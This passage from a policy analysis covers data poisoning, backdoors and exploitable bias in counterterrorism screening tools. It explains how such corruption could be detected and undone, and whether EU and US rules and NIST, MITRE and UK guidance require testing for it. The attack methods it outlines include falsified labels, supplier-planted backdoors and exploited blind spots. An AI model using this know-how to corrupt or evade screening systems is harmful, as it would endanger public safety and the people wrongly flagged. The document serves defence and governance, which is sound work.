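Investigators need evidence from inside the system, and can start with its logs if nobody could have altered them. The NSA recommends a signed, append-only ledger of changes to the data. Whoever revises a record signs the revision. If the database fails its certificate check before training, the agency should abort the training and audit the whole database. Either a damaged disk or a saboteur could cause the failure, but the audit would show which records had changed. Like other provenance records, the ledger would not show that an informant had lied.

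The agency can also rerun stored cases on an earlier version of the tool and compare the results:

| Result | Where to look |
|---|---|
| Both versions do well on old cases and badly on recent ones | Drift or evasion |
| Only the newer version does badly | The last update: false records, honest mistakes in the data, or a programming error |
| The same version now gives a stored case a different score | The model file, the software around it, or the computer |
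| The stored originals score correctly, but the live scores were wrong | The data feed |

The comparison works only if the agency kept the old version and the original inputs, and if the old version was clean, because a backdoor that both versions share would go unnoticed. Hershkovitz warns that defenders usually have no known clean baseline for how a model should behave.

The agency can test the tool on a fixed set of cases held back from training. If the tool still does well on them but badly on live cases, conditions in the world have probably changed. If it does worse on them than it used to, the tool itself has probably changed. The agency has to hide these cases from developers and suppliers, who could otherwise make sure that a corrupted model passed.

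In theory, held-back data can also expose poisoned records directly. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) proves that a poisoned record is never fully interchangeable with clean ones, so a statistical test could tell them apart. The proof uses a particular mathematical definition of an attack. Nobody knows the minimum amount of clean data such a test requires, which may be the most important question for an agency with 20 confirmed threats.

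When a tool's failures all involve the same group, that is strong evidence against chance. Suppose a tool misses six threats, and all six involve one smuggling network that accounts for a tenth of known cases. If the misses were unrelated, the probability of this would be 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If there were ten such networks, and investigators would have been equally suspicious of any of them, the probability would still be only one in 100,000. But the network may use a route that the tool has never handled well. To infer an attack, investigators would want evidence that an innocent cause would be unlikely to produce, such as 150 label changes made from one account on a Sunday night, all favouring that network.

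Investigators can have evidence of an attack without knowing who carried it out. When labels are changed from a user's account, the owner may have done it, or somebody may have stolen the password. If the owner did it, investigators still have to find out whether anyone else was behind it. If they are 90% sure that it was an attack, 80% sure of the person if it was, and 50% sure of the sponsor if they have the right person, they should be only 36% sure that all three conclusions are right. Hershkovitz reports that states use contractors and criminal groups to make responsibility easier to deny, and lists attribution among the problems that still need research.

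### Recovery

An agency can start limiting the damage before it knows whether there was an attack or who was responsible.

The agency should first suspend the tool or restrict what it can do. A tip tool might still move urgent tips to the front of the queue but no longer close any. Before changing anything else, the agency should copy the model, its data and its logs, because a hasty repair could destroy the evidence. Suspending the tool is disruptive even if the staff can work without it, and a false rumour of poisoning could be enough to cause a suspension. Restricting the tool only for the affected kinds of case, and setting a date to review the decision, would limit the disruption.

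The agency then restores a trusted version from before the earliest sign of corruption. That version was not trained on recent cases, so it may miss newer kinds of threat. Engineers can instead try to repair the current model by removing the parts of the network that seem to cause the bad behaviour (pruning) or by erasing the influence of particular records (unlearning). Hershkovitz says these methods are useful for containment but often leave some effects of the poisoning behind. Retraining on verified clean data is slower but more reliable.

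Next, the agency has to identify the affected decisions. It needs a record of every score, the version of the tool that produced it and the action that followed. Suppose the suspect version scored 200,000 cases in six months. The agency runs them all through the trusted version, and the two disagree on 2,000. The suspect version flagged 1,200 of these and passed 800. If privacy rules required the agency to delete some of the original inputs, it cannot rerun those cases and may have to rely on whatever officers wrote down at the time.

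Officials then recheck both groups. The 1,200 include people who may be under unjustified restrictions, and the 800 may include threats that nobody has examined. At half an hour each, the 2,000 cases would take ten analysts 12 or 13 eight-hour days. The analysts could begin with people in detention or on a list of military targets, and with people who passed and are due to travel soon. They should also sample the cases on which both versions agree, since both could be wrong.

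Finally, the agency notifies everyone who received the tool's output, including other agencies, banks and foreign services. They need to know which reports or names to withdraw, which dates the problem covers, and whether the sender still has independent grounds for suspicion, so a general warning would be of little use. The agency may hesitate because a precise notice also reveals a weakness. RAND recommends sharing information about incidents and attribution problems with allies, and reviewing each significant incident afterwards.

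If somebody is about to act on the output, the warning has to come first. Officials stopped the operation against the Chinese ship when aircraft were already in the air, so a warning that waited for a complete list of affected reports would have come too late.

### What retraining leaves in place

Retraining changes how a tool scores future cases. It does not reach back into other databases and remove what the old version put there.

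Suppose a corrupted tool flags a harmless man in March, and an officer adds him to a watchlist. In April, a foreign partner copies the entry. The agency discovers the corruption in June and retrains the tool, which now gives the man a risk score of 0.05. Both entries remain, and border officers in two countries continue to stop him. Similarly, a dangerous person whom the old version cleared keeps any travel permit or clean record it helped them obtain until an official reopens the case.

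Old output can also come back as apparent confirmation if the foreign partner reports the man as a suspect without mentioning that it got his name from the agency.

The agency can correct this only if it has recorded why each entry exists. If the tool's score was the only reason for adding the man, an official can delete the entry and ask the partner to do the same. If an informant had also named him, the official has to judge whether that report is enough by itself. If the entry reads only "suspected terrorist", the official can't tell which case applies, and someone would have to investigate the man again from the beginning.

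## Whether existing frameworks neglect these risks

Most precautions against a corrupted tool take time or money. An agency has to keep old versions of its models, examine cases that nobody flagged and record why each name is on a list. Some agencies may do this by choice, but more will if a rule requires it. Several researchers say that existing frameworks overlook dangers of this kind. Their criticisms cover laws and treaties, which bind governments, and strategies, standards and guidance, which usually do not.

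### Who makes the charge

In a study published on 29 September 2026, RAND found that research on military AI and stability mostly considers systems that work as intended and pays little attention to what happens when an adversary disrupts them. As a result, RAND said, proposals for governing military AI "rarely address these risks". Its main concern was stability between states, and it studied military systems and critical infrastructure. That includes software that nominates targets, but not software that ranks tips, travellers or payments. RAND was also criticising proposals, which may omit risks that existing rules already cover.

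Other organisations have given the subject some attention. The European Leadership Network's *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI enabled military systems* discusses how such attacks could affect global stability. The Atlantic Council worked with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist on how adversaries might counter the alliance's AI.

Heath (2026) argues in *Closing the Gap*, an article for GNET, that existing frameworks neglect a different risk, terrorist use of advanced general-purpose AI models. He reviewed the frameworks that governments and AI companies use to manage these models' gravest dangers. None of the three company frameworks he compares, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, treats terrorism as a separate risk, although OpenAI's mentions terrorists in connection with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models does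 not list terrorist use as a risk category either.

Heath writes about terrorists who use chatbots to plan attacks or produce propaganda. The companies could follow all his recommendations without making an agency's screening tool any harder to poison. His article comes closest to discussing attacks on counterterrorism tools when it covers a shared database of hashes that technology companies use to recognise known terrorist images and videos. AI-generated material can evade the database. This is an attack on a matching tool, but companies run that tool for their own platforms. GIFCT (2025), the industry body behind the database, had already analysed 13 AI governance frameworks, also focusing on terrorists' use of generative AI.

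The United Nations has also concentrated on the use of AI as a means of attack. *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), a report by the UN's crime research institute (UNICRI) and its counterterrorism centre (UNCCT), notes that criminals also treat AI as a target, but its subject is malicious use. Of the 16 kinds it lists, the closest to an attack on a screening tool is the morphed passport, whose photograph blends two faces so that either person may pass as its holder. At an expert meeting on the report, all 27 participants thought it at least somewhat likely that terrorists would use AI maliciously, but nobody asked them about attacks on the AI that agencies use.

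In *AI, counter-terrorism and global governance*, the political scientist Alice Martini (2024) calls counterterrorism a "problematic exception" in the emerging regulation of AI, because lawmakers often exempt it from rules that apply to other uses. She concedes that agencies face some constraints. Data protection law limits what they can collect, for example, and US intelligence agencies have an ethics framework for AI. But she considers these efforts fragmented and often unenforceable. Her concern is human rights abuse by powerful governments, and *Developing CTS 4-o* (Martini, 2025) proposes a research programme on the same theme. The exemptions also matter for the security of the tools, because a clause that exempts counterterrorism from a law's protection of rights usually exempts it from the law's security requirements too.

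### The argument and its first two premises

No critic mentioned here makes the full case that frameworks neglect attacks on counterterrorism tools. A reader can assemble it from four claims:

1. Counterterrorism agencies rely on decision-support tools.
2. Adversaries could feasibly poison these tools, plant backdoors in them or exploit their biases.
3. The rules that bind the agencies do not require them to test for such attacks.
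4. The guidance that describes the attacks does not bind the agencies.

If all four are true, an agency could obey every rule that applies to it without ever checking whether somebody had corrupted its tool.

The evidence for the first claim is strongest for armed forces. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the US military has used the Maven Smart System for targeting decisions in the war with Iran, and Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems. For civilian agencies, the best evidence is that the Department of Homeland Security classes some of its law-enforcement tools as high-impact. For many other tools, an inventory entry shows only that the agency has the software.

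Some often-cited examples of reliance do not involve machine learning. *States’ Prevention of Terrorism and the Rule of Law* (2022), from the ICCT, a counterterrorism research centre in The Hague, points to RADAR-iTE, which the German federal police introduced in 2017 to assess suspected Islamist extremists. The police rely on it, since a high risk rating can lead to wiretapping, electronic monitoring or preventive detention. But RADAR-iTE is a rule-based questionnaire that officers fill in. It has no training data to poison, although a false report could still change an officer's answers.

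The America First Policy Institute's *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security* (2026) suggests that reliance may be lower than the argument assumes. It says that many institutions, especially in the US government, have been slow to deploy AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), partly because of a legitimate fear of attacks such as model poisoning. The institute wants stronger security standards so that agencies can adopt agents faster. The word "neglect" also fits this account poorly, since an agency that delays a purchase for fear of poisoning has not overlooked the risk.

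The main objection to the second claim is that many attacks are impractical, as Zhang and colleagues found for military algorithms. They added that an adversary could instead use proven methods that do not attack the algorithm. Terrorist groups also have less access and skill than states or insiders.

A rule can be worthwhile even if an attack is unlikely, however. Suppose an annual test costs $100,000 and would detect half of all successful attacks in time to prevent the damage, and that an undetected attack would cost $50 million. The test pays for itself if the yearly chance of a successful attack is above:

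100,000 / (0.5 × 50,000,000) = 0.004, or 0.4%

Nobody knows the true chance for any agency, but it must differ greatly between a military targeting system and a small police force's tip queue. The second claim is therefore a better argument for a duty to test the most consequential tools than for a duty to test all of them.

### What European law requires

The third claim is wrong about at least one major law. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, "model poisoning" and inputs designed to make the model err. The Act uses "model poisoning" to mean the manipulation of pre-trained components, which is one of the main ways to plant a backdoor.

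Many counterterrorism tools count as high-risk under the Act, including software that police use to profile people during investigations and software that border agencies use to assess whether a traveller poses a security risk. The Act also requires developers of these tools to reduce the risk that biased outputs will feed back into a system that keeps learning, as happens when a police force trains a tip model on its own earlier decisions.

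The Act treats bias mainly as a harm to people. Developers must examine their data for biases that could endanger health and safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A tool that misses most of the threats from one group arguably endangers public safety, so the wording could cover exploitable bias. But the Act does not specifically require developers to compare miss rates between groups, and a developer who thinks only of discrimination may compare just the false positive rates.

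Article 2 then excludes AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which removes many of the most sensitive tools from the Act. The word "exclusively" matters because counterterrorism involves both police and intelligence work. If a police force and a domestic intelligence service buy the same program to rank tips about extremists, and both receive the same corrupted model, the Act can apply to the police force's use and not to the intelligence service's.

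Payment monitoring also falls largely outside the high-risk category. The Act's introductory text says that software that financial intelligence units use for administrative analysis under money-laundering law should not count as high-risk law-enforcement AI, and the Act makes a similar exception for software that detects financial fraud.

The duties also do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which include policing and border control. As adopted in 2024, the Act gave AI components of the EU's large border databases, including ETIAS, until the end of 2030 to comply if they entered service early enough. In most policing and border cases, the developer will assess its own compliance, without an outside body testing the model for poisoning.

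The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) is a treaty that commits the states that ratify it to promoting the reliability and security of AI systems and respecting equality, but it does not set technical tests. States may exempt activities that protect their national security interests, provided those activities comply with international law, and the treaty does not cover national defence. It does cover ordinary policing, so here too some counterterrorism work is covered and some can be exempted.

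### What binds American agencies

In the United States, the rules depend on whether a tool is part of a national security system. House Republican Policy Committee (2026) summarises the legal definition as any information system run by or for the federal government that involves intelligence activities, related code-making and code-breaking, the command of military forces, or equipment integral to a weapon. A system like Skynet would qualify, but much of the software that civilian agencies use to sort tips or screen travellers probably does not.

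The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) currently governs AI in national security. President Trump signed it on 5 June, replacing a 2024 memorandum from the Biden administration. NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to use "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, evaluation, validation and verification. Agencies must also ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system without the government's knowledge and approval.

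The memorandum does not use the terms "data poisoning" or "backdoor", but its wording covers many of the same risks. Someone who holds the trigger to a backdoor has the ability to degrade the system. The memorandum's definition of AI security extends to data pipelines, labelling systems and models, and its definition of incident response includes adversarial attacks. It is less clear whether "modified" covers a model that was already corrupt when the agency received it. A contract is a weak safeguard against that problem, because the supplier may not know about the backdoor or may be willing to sign despite knowing about it.

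The memorandum prohibits agencies from using AI to "embed ideological bias" and requires respect for civil liberties. Neither clause addresses a tool that misses far more threats in one group than in another.

The memorandum left the details to later documents. A governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex were due by 3 September 2026. Officials had until 3 October to submit baseline AI security practices and standard methods for testing AI, both for review before any publication. These documents could turn the general duty to test into a specific duty to look for poisoning or backdoors.

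The memorandum may leave agencies less time to test models, because it tells them to make the most advanced ones available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. Two experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* note that the memorandum revokes certain restrictions from the Biden years. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that the memorandum pays only lip service to constitutional rights. That civil-liberties complaint does not show that the new rule protects tools from sabotage less well than the old one did.

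The White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) a week later. It covers the cybersecurity of all national security systems and re-establishes the Committee on National Security Systems, whose directives agencies must obey. All relevant standards from NIST, the US standards institute, apply as a minimum unless the committee decides otherwise. The director of the NSA can issue emergency orders when a serious threat appears, and agencies must report incidents above a set threshold.

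Congress has been more specific about the military. The defence authorization act for 2026 ordered the Pentagon to write a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI that covers threats such as model tampering and supply-chain attacks.

Outside national security systems, civilian agencies follow M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. They must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. The memorandum describes these duties in general terms, so an agency could satisfy them with the usual accuracy tests, which a model with a backdoor may well pass.

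### Guidance that describes the attacks

The most detailed descriptions of these attacks are in non-binding documents. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) sorts attacks by the attacker's aims, access and knowledge, and covers data poisoning, backdoors, evasion and instructions planted in the documents a model reads. It also lists defences and their limits. ATLAS, a public knowledge base from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, catalogues techniques attackers have used or researchers have demonstrated, including poisoning training data and tampering with models.

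*AI Data Security*, the 2025 guidance from the NSA and its partners, gives practical advice on data provenance, digitally signed changes and data drift, and is written partly for owners of national security systems. The UK's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (2025) identifies data poisoning as a distinctive risk of AI. Its 13 principles for developers and operators include securing supply chains and testing models, but compliance is voluntary.

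The Department of Homeland Security, which includes the US border agency, has known about adversarial AI threats since at least 2023, when its science directorate published a study of them. Like the other documents, the study does not require agencies to run any tests.

The UN's Global Counter-Terrorism Strategy is a General Assembly document and does not bind governments. It deals with terrorists' use of new technology but sets no technical requirements for agencies' software. According to Heath, the UN counterterrorism office has also published a voluntary guide to AI for people who work on preventing extremism, with a template for assessing risks.

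The table compares the main texts. "General" means that broad wording about security, reliability or testing could cover the attack without naming it.

| Framework | Poisoning | Backdoors | Exploitable bias | Applies to counterterrorism agencies? | Binds them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Partly | Partly | Police and border agencies, but not purely national-security uses | Yes, from December 2027 or later |
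| Council of Europe convention | General | General | Partly | States may leave out national security | Only states that ratify it |
| White House AI memorandum | General | General | No | National security systems | Yes |
| White House cybersecurity memorandum | General | General | No | National security systems | Yes |
| US budget office memorandum M-25-21 | General | General | Partly | Federal civilian agencies' other systems | Yes, with waivers |
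| NIST's 2025 taxonomy | Yes | Yes | No | Anyone may use it | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Yes | Yes | No | Anyone may use it | No |
| *AI Data Security* | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| UK AI security code | Yes | Partly | No | Developers and operators in general | No |
| UN counterterrorism strategy | No | No | No | Yes, as policy | No |

The fourth claim is therefore broadly right, but guidance can acquire legal effect. An agency can require a supplier to follow a guidance document by writing it into the contract. The UK code became the basis for a technical specification from ETSI, a European standards body, and under the AI Act a developer that follows officially recognised standards is presumed to comply.

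NIST's work could become binding in a similar way, because its standards now apply to national security systems unless the Committee on National Security Systems decides otherwise. The 2025 taxonomy probably does not qualify, since it describes attacks and defences instead of setting requirements. But in August 2025 NIST proposed AI-specific versions of the security controls that federal agencies already use, and any that become relevant NIST standards would apply by default.

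### Whether general security rules are enough

Defenders of the existing rules could reply that agencies do not need special rules for AI, because controlling access to data, checking suppliers and testing software also make poisoning harder. The Atlantic Council's comparison of military AI with existing cyber risks gives this argument some support. But the council adds that the consequences change once a military depends on the system, because interference with data or models could affect the military's ability to see, decide and act.

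In *Safeguarding AI*, a primer from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, Fatima writes that traditional tools such as vulnerability management "remain paramount" and warns that excessive precaution could hinder innovation. But she also calls specialised techniques against these attacks essential. She suggests that models trained on large, varied datasets may be less prone to poisoning than models trained on small, specific ones. This offers little reassurance in counterterrorism, where an agency with 20 confirmed threats has a very small dataset.

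The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), an assessment commissioned by the British government, distinguishes AI weaknesses, which exist only because a system uses AI, from ordinary software weaknesses, which would remain without it. The assessment warns that AI brings risks that traditional practices "may not sufficiently address".

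General rules handle some of these attacks well. If an outsider breaks into a case database and changes labels, the agency needs the same access controls and monitoring as for any other database. If someone replaces a model file during delivery, checking the supplier's digital signature should reveal it. Logs can help identify an employee who misuses permission to label cases, although probably only after the damage is done.

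Other attacks do not break any ordinary security rule. An informant who supplies a false report or a member of the public who sends a misleading tip is using the system as intended. A supplier can plant a backdoor before it signs the file. A group that chooses a courier the tool tends to overlook does not touch the agency's computers. In these cases, an auditor could find every access control in order and not know that the tool was giving bad answers.

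General rules also depend on people recording flaws as vulnerabilities. Security teams normally work from catalogues of known vulnerabilities, each with a description and often a repair. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) says that clear standards are still needed for classifying AI-specific weaknesses and fitting them into this process. Without such standards, one agency might report a poisoned model as a security flaw while another treated it as poor performance. A duty to repair known vulnerabilities would then apply only to the first agency's model.

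The people who have to apply the rules may lack the knowledge as well. The British assessment included interviews with five organisations in insurance, banking and media. Some did not know that they used AI or what risks came with it, while others knew the risks but lacked the expertise to manage them. Five companies are too few to generalise from, and counterterrorism agencies presumably have more security specialists than most organisations. But a small police force that buys a tip-ranking product may be in much the same position as those companies.

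A stronger argument against special rules is that nobody yet knows how to perform some of the tests. TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme, could not find a reliable way to detect backdoors in large language models. An agency could not comply with a law that required it to prove its assistant had no backdoor, and a mandatory scan might produce a certificate of little value. Repairs can also cause harm. The European Leadership Network notes that making AI more resilient often reduces its performance, and that fixing one vulnerability may make another worse.

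This argument is weaker for some precautions. Agencies already know how to record where data came from, keep clean copies of old models and plant test cases. A rule could require these measures even if they don't prove that a model is clean.

### Whether classified practice fills the gap

The public texts may also give a misleading picture because agencies could be following stricter rules in secret. The White House's AI memorandum provides for a classified annex and for test methods at "appropriate classification levels". The intelligence community paid for years of research on backdoors, and the NSA helped write the guidance on poisoned data, so officials know about these attacks and may well test for them.

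Publishing the exact tests would help an adversary prepare a model that passes them. An agency can therefore have a legitimate reason to keep its tests secret, so the absence of a public test is only weak evidence that the agency has no test.

Secret practice does not prove that the gap is closed, however. An agency that knows about an attack may not check every tool for it, and outsiders cannot tell a thorough secret programme from an empty one. An agency could let outsiders judge without revealing its methods by publishing the duty to test and having inspectors with security clearance report whether it complied.

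Secret rules also have limited reach. A national intelligence service can follow a classified annex, but banks, local police forces and many suppliers cannot read it, even though their products and reports end up in counterterrorism work. If a bank's corrupted software fails to flag a payment, the bank will not report it, however carefully the government's analysts test their own tools. A company that trains models for several customers cannot design its data checks around a requirement it has never seen.

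### The version of the charge that holds up

Several existing frameworks address these attacks. NIST and MITRE describe them in detail, and the AI Act names data poisoning in binding law. By early 2024, the British assessment had found 100 publications on the cybersecurity risks to AI. Some counterterrorism agencies also face binding security duties. American national security agencies have to test their AI, and European police forces will have to protect high-risk systems against poisoning.

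The texts support a narrower criticism, that the duty to test and the description of what to test for are mostly in different documents, at least among those that are public. The documents that describe poisoning and backdoors most fully are voluntary. The public rules that bind intelligence services and armed forces tend to require security or testing in general terms, and the European law that is more specific excludes purely national-security uses. This criticism could soon be out of date in the United States if the baseline practices that the June memorandum ordered include specific tests.

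RAND's study summary, *Implications for strategic stability of attacks on military AI systems*, recommends that governments include these attacks in wider debates on AI governance and build expertise outside their technical teams. That would help with military AI, where an attack could start a crisis between states. Police forces and border agencies would benefit more if regulators said which checks count as adequate testing.

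The case that existing frameworks neglect these risks is strongest for exploitable bias, which security rules and fairness rules can both miss. None of the texts in the table specifically requires an agency to compare how many threats its tool misses in different groups, or to treat a large difference as a security problem. Because there are so few confirmed threats, a workable rule would have to accept planted cases and other indirect tests as evidence.
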